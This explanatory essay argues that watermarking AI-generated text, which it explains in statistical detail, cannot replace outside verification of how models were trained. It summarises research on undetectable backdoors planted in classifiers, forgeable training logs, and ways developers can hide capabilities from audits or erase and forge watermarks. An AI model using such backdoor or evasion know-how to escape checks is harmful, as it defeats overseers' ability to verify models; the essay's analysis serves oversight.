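# Why watermarking AI outputs cannot replace verifying how AI models are trained

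## Where a text came from and how a model was trained

An output watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated content that software can detect. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words, and finding it shows that a particular company's AI system was probably used in writing the passage. Training verification is any process by which an outside party checks a developer's claim about how it trained a model, such as which data or how much computing power it used.

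The origin of a text and the training of a model are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "provenance" for both. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) uses it for the origin of a piece of writing. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) applies it to models, meaning the data and computation that went into making them. The way developers build these systems shows why knowing where a text came from does not tell us how the model was trained.

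### How developers make a language model

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a model often has many billions of weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The developer runs example text through the network, and the algorithm measures how badly the network predicted the text, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

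The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers refine this base model in post-training. They may fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Many developers keep fine-tuning their models after release.

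Some training material can come from another model, as in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The report cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. A short step late in training can therefore greatly affect what the finished model can do.

Training produces a file of weights. The file contains no list of the training documents and no record of how much computation was used.

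### How a model writes, and where the watermark enters

Once training is over, the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "sugary" is very unlikely to come next, while "overcast" and "grey" are both quite likely. Ordinary software then draws a random number and uses it to pick a token in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the process repeats, without changing the model's weights.

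To add the watermark, the software replaces the random number used to choose the next token with one it computes from a secret key and the few tokens just before. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but somebody who knows pi could later work out from the list of moves where they came from.

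Watermarks of this kind are added after training, when the model generates text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method on which Anthropic bases its own, and states that it changes only the sampling procedure and not training. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a standard model can generate watermarked text without retraining, and that the watermark can be detected without knowing the model's weights.

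The watermarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use do not record how their models were trained, because a watermark can be added, left off or weakened after training. OpenAI lets business customers who use its programming interface turn the text watermark on or leave it off, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Anthropic has added watermarks to models it released before it began watermarking. For six of those models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may become unreliable when a customer changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

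One kind of watermark does come from training. Dathathri and colleagues also describe "data-driven" watermarks, for which the developer trains the model on special trigger phrases so that it later responds to them in a recognisable way. Developers use them mainly to expose unauthorised use of a model. These watermarks appear only when someone enters the trigger, so they are of little use for labelling everyday text.

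### Two questions

Watermark detection tests whether a particular system produced a text, while training verification tests whether a developer made a model the way it says it did.

A developer can pass a watermark check and fail a check of how it trained its model, or the reverse. A developer that trained on pirated books and lied about it can still watermark all of its model's output, and a detector would find the watermark. If another developer is honest about its training but sells its model with the watermark switched off, the detector would find nothing.

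A watermark can point to a model, and a reader can then look up what is known about that model, but only if someone has already established those facts by other means. The pointer is also imprecise. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models, from several generations, whose text carries watermarks, and describes a detected mark only as a sign that Claude may have generated or processed the content. The company says the key is used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote the passage.

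*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also separates verifying AI-generated content from verifying training. It sorts verification problems by what a verifier would check. It lists training data under data, computing workloads under compute, and "proof of learning" (evidence that someone did the computation behind a model) under models, while the verification of AI-generated content comes under deployment.

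### What a developer might claim about training

Choi and colleagues name several outsiders with reasons to ask how a model was trained: customers, regulators, and rival states that do not trust one another's statements about militarily significant systems. Rights holders also have a reason to ask, since they want to know whether a developer used their work. These groups would want different claims checked, as in the invented examples below.

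| What the claim concerns | Example | Who might ask | Negative claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data included | "We trained the model on this set of safety examples." | A customer | No |
| Data excluded | "We used none of this publisher's books." | A rights holder | Yes |
| Computing power | "We stayed below the agreed ceiling." | A treaty partner | Yes, for a ceiling; no, for a minimum |
| Procedure | "We ran the safety fine-tuning that our documentation describes." | A regulator | No |
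| Descent from another model | "We built this model by fine-tuning a named public one." | A customer | No, though "we did not distil a rival's model" is |
| Other training runs | "We carried out no training beyond the runs we declared." | A treaty partner | Yes |

The last column matters most for what follows. A developer claiming that some data went into a model needs good evidence about that data, but a claim that something stayed out requires an account of everything that went in, because any gap in the account could contain the forbidden material. A claim that training stayed under a limit on computing power also requires a complete account, since it means that no further computation took place. The claim about other runs is broader still, because it concerns models that the outside party may never have seen.

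Choi and colleagues describe two kinds of cheating that fit this division. In data subtraction, the developer secretly trains on only part of the reported dataset, which falsifies a claim of inclusion. In data addition, the developer trains on the reported dataset plus other data, which falsifies a claim of exclusion. A developer who says "we trained on exactly this dataset" is making both claims.

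### Who checks, and what they can see

The literature calls the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Choi and colleagues define a sound checking procedure as one that an honest prover should pass with high probability and that a prover who reports false data should fail with high probability, even after trying hard to forge the evidence. They assume a prover who will lie only if it expects not to be caught, so a check can deter lying without being perfect.

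A verifier's access to a model limits what it can check. With black-box access, a verifier can send queries to the model and read the responses. With white-box access, it can also see the weights. Watermark detection requires only a passage of text and the key, so it works even if the model has been switched off or deleted. Verifying how a model was trained tends to require more. Choi and colleagues point out that black-box audits allow some probing, but that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from them and can falsify a report about its own data. In their proposal, the prover gives the verifier the weights, training data and records of the training run, on the assumption that the verifier will keep them secret.

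### Tests, p-values and false alarms

Watermark detection and many checks on training are statistical tests. Each test starts from the null hypothesis that there is nothing to find. The verifier then works out how surprising the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

In a simplified watermark, the key labels about half of all possible words "heads" and the rest "tails" at each position in a text, and the watermarked system chooses heads more often than tails. Someone writing without the key will choose heads about half the time by chance. Suppose 65 of a passage's 100 scored positions are heads. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 throws about twice in a thousand attempts, so the p-value is about 0.002. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the passage was written without the key (the null hypothesis), not the probability that a human wrote the passage.

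The verifier also has to decide how many heads count as a detection. If the threshold is 63 or more, the verifier will wrongly flag about six in every thousand unmarked passages, and that share is the false-positive rate. The verifier will also miss some marked passages. If the watermark raises the share of heads to 65 per cent on average, roughly three in ten marked passages will still have fewer than 63 heads and go undetected. With 400 positions instead of 100, and the same false-positive rate, the verifier would miss almost none.

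Real detectors behave in a similar way. Rijo reports OpenAI's figures for its text watermark, textGrain, on passages about psychology. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of passages of 200 tokens and about 95 per cent of passages of 400. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common marked passages are in the text the verifier searches. Among 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the mark, a detector with those error rates would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 99, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

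*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) formally states the hypotheses of a watermark detection test. Under the null hypothesis, the words have no connection with the key. Under the alternative, some share of the positions still depends on the key, and editing or paraphrase has replaced the rest. Neither hypothesis involves training data or computing power. The proposed detector does not even need the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Two models with different training histories would get the same score if they wrote the same passage. To check a claim about training, a verifier needs a null hypothesis about how the model was made, and evidence that would look different if that hypothesis were false.

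### Marking spread in 2026 and checks on training lagged

Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024. The larger change came when the marking duties in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. A grace period for generative systems already on the EU market ended on December 2, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Anthropic says the accompanying code of practice has around 190 signatories. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that accepted the new rules. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) described OpenAI's watermarking as mainly for images and audio. By October, OpenAI had announced text watermarks for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU. Anthropic marks text from supported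 models worldwide.

Nothing comparable happened for training. The AI Act requires some disclosure, and OpenAI publishes summaries of the content it used to train its general-purpose models, but OpenAI writes those summaries itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models, and least about the models that companies use only internally. Methods for checking developers' claims exist, but mostly in research papers. Choi and colleagues tested their method on two language models and present it as an initial proposal, without proof that it would withstand every attack.

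## How a text watermark works and what detecting one certifies

The software feeds the key and the preceding tokens into a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that look random but are always the same for the same input. It uses these numbers to choose each new token. Someone with the key can therefore run the same function over the finished text and count how often the words agree with its results. Watermarking schemes use the numbers in different ways, and some change how often the model uses each word while others do not.

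### Green lists

The heads-and-tails watermark described earlier is a simple form of the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each position, the pseudorandom function sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities and samples as usual. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50 per cent chance of coming next, and the bonus is 2. If only "overcast" is green, its chance rises to 88 per cent. The lists change from position to position, so "grey" may get the bonus elsewhere in the text.

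Green lists change the model's average output. If a model gives one word a 90 per cent chance and an alternative 10 per cent, the likelier word appears only about 83 per cent of the time when averaged over all the ways the key could colour the two words. This happens because the likelier word's probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall much further. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, call such schemes distortion-based and describe the harm to the text as modest but measurable.

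### Aaronson's 2022 proposal

Shortly after starting a leave at OpenAI in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme that keeps the model's probabilities intact. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes it as replacing some of the entropy in the model's output with the output of a pseudorandom function. Entropy here measures how much choice the model has. It is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is.

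In this scheme, usually called Gumbel-max, the key gives every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. If the model assigned the token a probability p, the software calculates r^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. Here is an invented example:

| Next word | Model's probability (p) | Number from the key (r) | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
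| damp | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

"Damp" is chosen, although the model gave it only a 10 per cent chance, because its number was very high. Over many different keys, it would be chosen exactly 10 per cent of the time. This is because −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p, and the token with the highest r^(1/p) has the shortest wait. Since the rates add up to 1, each token has the shortest wait with probability p.

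To detect the mark, the software recalculates r for every token in a passage. In text written without the key, r averages 0.5. In marked text, a token that the model gave probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p). This average is 0.91 for a token with a probability of 10 per cent, 0.67 for one with a probability of 50 per cent, and barely above 0.5 for one that was almost certain.

A drawback of this scheme is that the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. Each answer taken alone is as good as an unmarked one, but a user who asks for five versions of a slogan may get the same one five times. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, uses two keys instead of one to restore some of the variety.

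### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number for each candidate, called a g-value. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher g-value advances, and the last one left becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the g-values and averages them over the passage.

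In a tournament with a single match, the watermark signal comes from the draws in which the two candidate words differ. Suppose two words are equally likely and each g-value is either 0 or 1. Half the time the software draws the same word twice, so the key cannot affect the choice and the winner's g-value averages 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both words, the one with the higher g-value wins, and the winner's g-value averages 0.75. The overall average is 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. If one of the words had a 98 per cent chance, the two candidates would differ only about 4 per cent of the time, and the average would fall to 0.51. Real tournaments have more rounds, each with its own g-values, so they leave more evidence per token.

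SynthID-Text leaves the average output unchanged when each match has two candidates. Both candidates are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and each is equally likely to win across all possible keys, so the winner follows those probabilities too. A distortionary setting gives a stronger signal but shifts the probabilities. Nemecek and colleagues tested the non-distortionary setting on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark changed prose no more than a different random seed did. On programming problems, Gemma's success rate did not measurably change, while Llama's fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent.

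### textGrain

OpenAI's textGrain limits how far the key can determine each word choice. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, the key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block a random score in each of several columns. The software picks a column at random and raises the probability of the blocks that score well in it. Every word must keep its original probability when averaged over the columns, so textGrain also leaves the average output unchanged. The key may remove no more than a set fraction of the entropy in each choice. The rest stays random, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

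The drawback of textGrain is a fainter mark in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study detection as texts get longer and more predictable at the same time. For an unedited text of n tokens and a fixed number of columns, no test can reliably detect textGrain if the chance of the model choosing a token other than its most likely one shrinks faster than 1/√n. For Aaronson's scheme, the limit is 1/n. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these limits correspond very roughly to a chance at each token of 1 in 100 for textGrain and 1 in 10,000 for Aaronson's scheme.

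### Scoring a passage

Green lists give the simplest arithmetic. Lecture slides from UC San Diego state the score as

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens scored, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

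If half the vocabulary is green, a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones by chance. If it contains 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Text written without the key would score that high about once in 100,000 passages. The earlier example of 65 heads in 100 had the same 65 per cent share but a p-value of about 2 in 1,000, so doubling the length made the result more than a hundred times less likely to arise by chance.

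The calculation assumes that each token is separate evidence. But the key gives a repeated phrase the same result each time, so the slides include an optional step that counts repeated phrases only once.

A strict threshold also reduces false alarms when most of the text is unmarked. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 passages carried the mark, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produced about 99 false alarms. If the verifier instead requires 130 green tokens out of 200, it should expect about one false alarm in ten such collections. But it would find only about half of the marked passages, assuming that the watermark raises the green share to 65 per cent on average. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. Even an all-green passage must have at least 16 tokens to reach that threshold.

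### Short and predictable text

The table below shows the same watermark applied to three invented passages. In the last, the model has no real choice for 160 of the 200 tokens, as in a list of dates or a standard piece of code. Those tokens are green half the time, as they would be in anyone else's text.

| Passage | Green tokens | z | How often unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
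| 200 tokens of prose | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60 tokens of prose | 39 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 200 tokens, 160 of them fixed | 106 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |

A better detector cannot fully solve this problem. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the example of "The quick brown fox", which a person and a model would both continue with "jumps over the lazy dog". *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that, for schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, the average evidence from a token cannot exceed the entropy that the key removes. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a choice with odds of 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits, so it would take about twelve such choices to provide as much evidence as one even choice can.

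At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Nemecek and colleagues detected the SynthID-Text watermark in 39 per cent of 200-token prose passages and in 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token passages. They also measured how often the detector ranked a watermarked sample above an unmarked one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. The detector did so about 80 per cent of the time for prose but only 55 to 57 per cent of the time for code. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

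OpenAI's detection rates for textGrain are much higher, including about 80 per cent at 200 tokens. The gap does not show that textGrain is the better method, because OpenAI tested different models on passages about psychology, and Nemecek and colleagues used a basic detector that averages the g-values. Rijo reports that OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics. According to the United Nations University, the EU's code of practice exempts texts of under 200 tokens.

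### What a positive result supports

A detection supports the proposition that some of this text was probably sampled with this key.

A positive result shows only that some of the text is watermarked, because the score is a total for the whole passage. If a person writes 200 tokens and adds 200 from the watermarked model above, the combined text will contain about 230 green tokens out of 400. That gives z = 3, which is enough to flag the text at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, even though the person wrote half of it.

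Detection gives only a probable result, partly because unmarked text occasionally scores high by chance. Rewriting can also erase a watermark, and outsiders can forge one, so a study by the European Commission (2026) judges marking techniques partly by how well the marks survive editing and how hard they are to forge.

The key affects only sampling, so the test result is evidence of how someone generated the text. It doesn't show where the ideas came from, whether the text is true, or how the developer trained the model.

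The key identifies whoever controls it, normally a company. If the company uses one key for all its models, detection does not show which of them produced the text. A developer could add detail with a multi-bit watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues describe as carrying a short message such as a model version or an account number. SynthID-Text in its published form carries no message. A version number would narrow the search to one model, but the reader would have to trust the developer to assign the numbers correctly.

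### Edited, translated and mixed text

When a person asks a model to proofread a draft, the model writes the whole text out again, token by token. It copies nearly every token from the draft, so the watermark key can influence very few choices. If the model really chooses only 10 tokens out of 200, the watermark in the examples above would produce 101 or 102 green tokens, where chance alone would produce 100. Anthropic says that a few corrections may be too little to register, but it also warns that proofread text can carry a mark. Axios noted that companies using Claude to tidy up their press releases might end up with an AI signature on them. The result depends on how much the model rewrites, and nobody outside the company knows how often proofread text ends up marked. Nemecek and colleagues point out that developers calculate false-positive rates for text with no watermark, and that few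 error rates have been published for human writing that a model has edited.

Translation gives a much clearer signal. A person may have written every sentence of the original, but the model chooses every word of the translation, so a long enough translation will usually test positive. That result is correct, because the software did sample the words with the key, but a teacher or editor would be wrong to take it as proof that the person did not write the piece. Earp (2026), in *Watermarks are not the solution*, argues that even perfect detection might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually.

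A detector that tests a long document as a whole can miss a marked excerpt within it. If the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens appears in a 2,000-token document otherwise written by people, the whole document will have about 1,030 green tokens. Its z-score will be 1.3, which is unremarkable, while the excerpt on its own still scores 4.2. Sander and colleagues therefore designed their detector to search for marked regions within a text. However, each region tested is another chance of a false alarm. A verifier that tests 100 unmarked passages at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent should expect to flag one of them, so it needs a stricter threshold for each.

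The detector classifies text from another company's model as unmarked, because the other company uses a different key and perhaps a different method. Nemecek and colleagues found no shared system for checking different companies' watermarks. Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram rely on stylistic patterns instead of a key, so they can flag text from any provider. Their accuracy depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing. OpenAI withdrew its own such detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough.

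### When the detector finds nothing

In the UC San Diego slides, the detector returns "no evidence" when a passage scores below the threshold, which is more accurate than "written by a human". Google's released detector has three possible results: watermarked, unwatermarked and uncertain.

The more often a detector misses marked text, the less a negative result means. Suppose half of a set of 200-token passages carry a watermark. At the 39 per cent detection rate Nemecek and colleagues measured, a passage that tests negative still has about a 38 per cent chance of being marked. At OpenAI's 80 per cent rate, the chance is about 17 per cent. For code, a negative result is almost no evidence that the watermark is absent.

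Even with a perfect detector, a negative result cannot show that no AI system was involved. The text may come from another company's model, or from a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet begun to watermark. The reasons Anthropic gives for a missing mark include that the passage is very short or that someone has mixed it into other writing.

### Who can run the detectors

According to Anthropic, its August 2026 watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

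Outsiders have to take some details of a watermark on trust. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a separate key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Nobody could tell from the text whether a company was doing this, how strong the watermark was, or when the software turned it off. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, but it has not published how predictable a token must be for this exception to apply.

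Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

OpenAI announced its text watermark on October 5, 2026, calling text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations." The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for users on all plans in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo notes that the documents do not explain which text is eligible. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. The company kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, but it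 plans to release the underlying technology as open source.

Watermark detection does not have to rely on secrecy. Nemecek and colleagues describe schemes with a public key that lets anyone check for a mark but not create one. With the current Claude and OpenAI text watermarks, however, a person who disputes a result depends on a test that the company designed and controls.

### Content credentials

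Images and other files can carry a different kind of evidence called a content credential, which is a signed statement in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the content). Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and news organisations also use, a credential can record which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. Claude attaches credentials to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, and OpenAI attaches them to the images its tools generate.

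The signature works much like the one that secures a website. The signer uses a private key to produce a code from the file and the statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the file or the statement afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature therefore makes it almost certain who signed the statement, whereas a watermark detector gives only a statistical result.

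Credentials are also easier to lose than watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading a file, converting it to another format or taking a screenshot can remove its credentials. OpenAI therefore also adds an invisible SynthID watermark to its images. The watermark contains less information but is more likely to survive.

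A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true. OpenAI tells users of its public checking tool that a detected signal does not confirm that the content is accurate, unedited or legally owned. A developer could sign a statement about its training data in the same way. The signature would prove that the developer made the statement, but an outsider who doubted the statement would still have to check the training.

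## Why a model's outputs do not fix its training history

Checking outputs is the easiest way for an outsider to learn something about an AI system, because nobody has to visit a laboratory or hand over weights. This matters most between governments. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, the openness a state needs to show that it is keeping an agreement may also make it less secure. The paper calls this tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A check that used only published text would avoid it. Watermarks are also already in use, and Claude's text watermark adds no tokens, delay or cost for customers, according to InfoQ (2026).

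Besides watermarks, output checks include tests for whether a model saw particular text in training. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents one that needs only a small number of queries and rivals several methods that require full access to the model. The paper argues that tests of this kind make it easier for outsiders to check whether commercial systems respect copyright.

Nobody seems to have argued that output checks could replace training verification. *Uncovering the Tells* concedes that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used specific data. The NTIA, a US government agency, asks where training material came from and who owns it, and separately asks which system generated an output and whether anyone altered it. The danger is that regulators will make the substitution without defending it, because they have a watermark detector and no way to check training. *Watermarking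 Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that watermarking could become "a symbol of oversight rather than a mechanism of accountability". Nemecek and colleagues find that nobody can verify some claims about watermarks until standards and audit bodies exist, so regulators would still have to trust the developer.

### Two laboratories with one key

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, build chatbots of the same design and use the same watermarking software with the same key. A trained its model only on permitted data, while B used the same data plus a collection of pirated books. A regulator has a passage from one of the chatbots and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the passage came from A. The regulator then runs the watermark detector on the passage, and it finds the watermark.

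Bayes' rule gives the value of this result:

odds of compliance after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a result if the developer complied, divided by its chance if the developer did not. If the detector finds the mark in 80 per cent of passages from either laboratory, the ratio for a detection is 0.8/0.8, or 1. The regulator started with odds of 4 to 1 that the developer had complied, and is still 80 per cent sure after the detection. A missed detection also has a ratio of 1 (0.2/0.2), so it would leave the odds at 4 to 1, as would a thousand detections.

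OpenAI embeds Google's SynthID watermark in its images under a partnership that began in May 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports. The mark would look the same whether the image model had learned from licensed or unlicensed photographs. Conversely, Anthropic is adding watermarks to some of its older models, so a model with a single training history has produced both unmarked and marked text.

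The ratio of detection rates is exactly 1 only if the two models are equally predictable, because a watermark is fainter in predictable text. Suppose the pirated books made B's model slightly more certain of its next word, and the detector finds the mark in 76 per cent of B's passages instead of 80. The ratio becomes 1.05, and a detection raises the regulator's confidence from 80 to 80.8 per cent. To use this small difference, the regulator would have to know both detection rates beforehand, which it would learn by studying models whose training it had already verified. Lawful changes, such as extra fine-tuning, could also shift predictability by as much.

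Developers who follow training rules may be more likely to watermark their output, which would make a watermark some evidence of compliance. If 90 per cent of compliant developers and 60 per cent of the others watermarked, detecting a watermark would raise a regulator's confidence that a developer was compliant from 80 to 86 per cent. But this evidence concerns the company's general conduct, and it would not last. EU law now requires both kinds of developer to mark their output. A developer with something to hide can also add a watermark after training, and will have an incentive to do so once regulators treat it as a good sign.

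Trigger-phrase watermarks that developers train into the weights are an exception. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that marking models helps organisations trace the models' origins. If a developer trains its model to answer a secret phrase with a random eight-digit number, a model without that training would guess the number about once in 100 million attempts. If a suspect model gives the right answer, somebody almost certainly trained it on the phrase or on the outputs of a model that could already produce the answer.

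This is very strong evidence for one training step, but the likelihood ratio for the rest of the training history is still about 1, because A and B could both have planted the same phrase. A verifier with only black-box access also can't rule out that ordinary software in front of the model recognised the phrase and returned the number without using the model.

### Histories that no feasible test can separate

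Two models with different training histories may give the same answers, or differ only where nobody will find the difference. A verifier who ignores watermarks and studies the content of a model's answers may therefore be unable to tell how the model was trained, even though the content depends on training.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same output for every input, but whose weights no longer change when someone tries to train it further by gradient descent, the standard method. The converted network has been through an extra step, but even unlimited queries could not distinguish it from the original.

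Their main results concern models whose outputs do differ. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the classifier on cases it has kept back and finds it accurate. However, the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that responds to a secret key. Anyone with the key can make tiny changes to a loan application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, to get it approved. The company could sell this to applicants as a service.

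Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the bank cannot discover the backdoor by testing. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart whose classifiers no efficient tester can tell from honest ones by querying them. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, such a tester cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing examples of altered applications does not help an outsider produce new ones.

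The theorem rules out finding a disagreement between the two models by any efficient search, however clever. This is much stronger than showing that random tests can miss rare disagreements. If two models merely disagreed on one random input in a million, 100,000 random queries would miss every disagreement about 90 per cent of the time, but a tester with a good idea of where to look might still find one.

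The proof covers classifiers, not language models that write text, and it concerns a skilled trainer who is trying to hide something. It doesn't imply that ordinary differences in training data have no visible effect. Still, it would be surprising if language models were easier to verify from their outputs than classifiers, since they accept a far wider range of inputs and produce a far wider range of outputs. For classifiers at least, a model can give clean results on every query a verifier could feasibly make even if its training included a forbidden step.

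The main objection to this argument is that an auditor can still learn a great deal from a model's outputs. Checking a rule about what a model can do may not require any knowledge of its training. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model's owner can prove a statistical claim about a fixed model, such as "it refuses 95 per cent of the dangerous requests in this test". The owner runs most of the evaluations and the auditor checks a small share. For a margin of error g, the owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. With a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. In this version, the auditor can also run the program that generates the test inputs.

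An auditor who tests a model's outputs can learn how often it refuses dangerous requests, but not why. The developer might have removed dangerous material from the training data, rewarded refusals in post-training, or distilled a model that already refused. A model's capabilities narrow the possible histories. For example, a model that writes fluent Icelandic must have learned it from Icelandic text or from another model's output. But capabilities don't reveal which text was used, and they are a poor guide to how much computing power went into training, because a developer can transfer some advanced abilities by distillation with very few examples.

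Memorised text is better evidence of what a model was trained on. If a model can reproduce several pages of an unpublished manuscript, chance and general writing skill are not plausible explanations. In cases like this, outputs can support a sound test of whether particular data was used in training.

Weaker traces are harder to use, and *Uncovering the Tells* gives four reasons. Its test relies on prefill, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, and some providers have withdrawn it from newer models. A provider could also disrupt the test by slightly altering its outputs. The researchers used writing from a different period to see how the model behaves on unfamiliar text, so some of the apparent signal may come from changes in the language or subject matter. Finally, a capable model can predict a lot of text it has never seen, which shrinks the difference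 the test is meant to measure, and this problem gets worse as models improve.

### What the weights leave open

A verifier with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. But the verifier may still be unable to identify the training data from the weights, because training combines the effects of many examples.

At each step, the training algorithm takes a small group of examples called a minibatch, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. If a minibatch has two examples, and one would raise a certain weight by 3 and the other by 1, the weight rises by 2. Two different examples that would raise it by 4 and 0 produce the same result. A substitute minibatch is much harder to find for a real model, because a huge number of weights would all have to match.

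Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned this observation into a formal concept called forgeability. They were studying unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of some data from a model, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent. Their definition starts from a training log that records the weights wᵢ and the minibatch xᵢ at each step i. A verifier replays each step with the update rule g and accepts the log if, every time,

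d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the recorded weights and the recalculated ones, and ε is a small tolerance for differences in rounding. A dataset D′ *forges* a dataset D if, for every exact log of training on D, someone could replace the minibatches with ones from D′ without changing any recorded weights, and the verifier would still accept the log. The two datasets are *forgeable* if each forges the other. If they are forgeable with ε = 0, training on one can produce exactly the same set of models as training on the other.

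The proof that such datasets exist uses the fact that averages over many examples vary little. If the update from a single example has variance σ², the average update from a minibatch of b examples, chosen at random from the same source, has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a minibatch's update falls ε or more from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 per cent for minibatches of 10,000. Two updates that both fall within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so one minibatch can replace the other.

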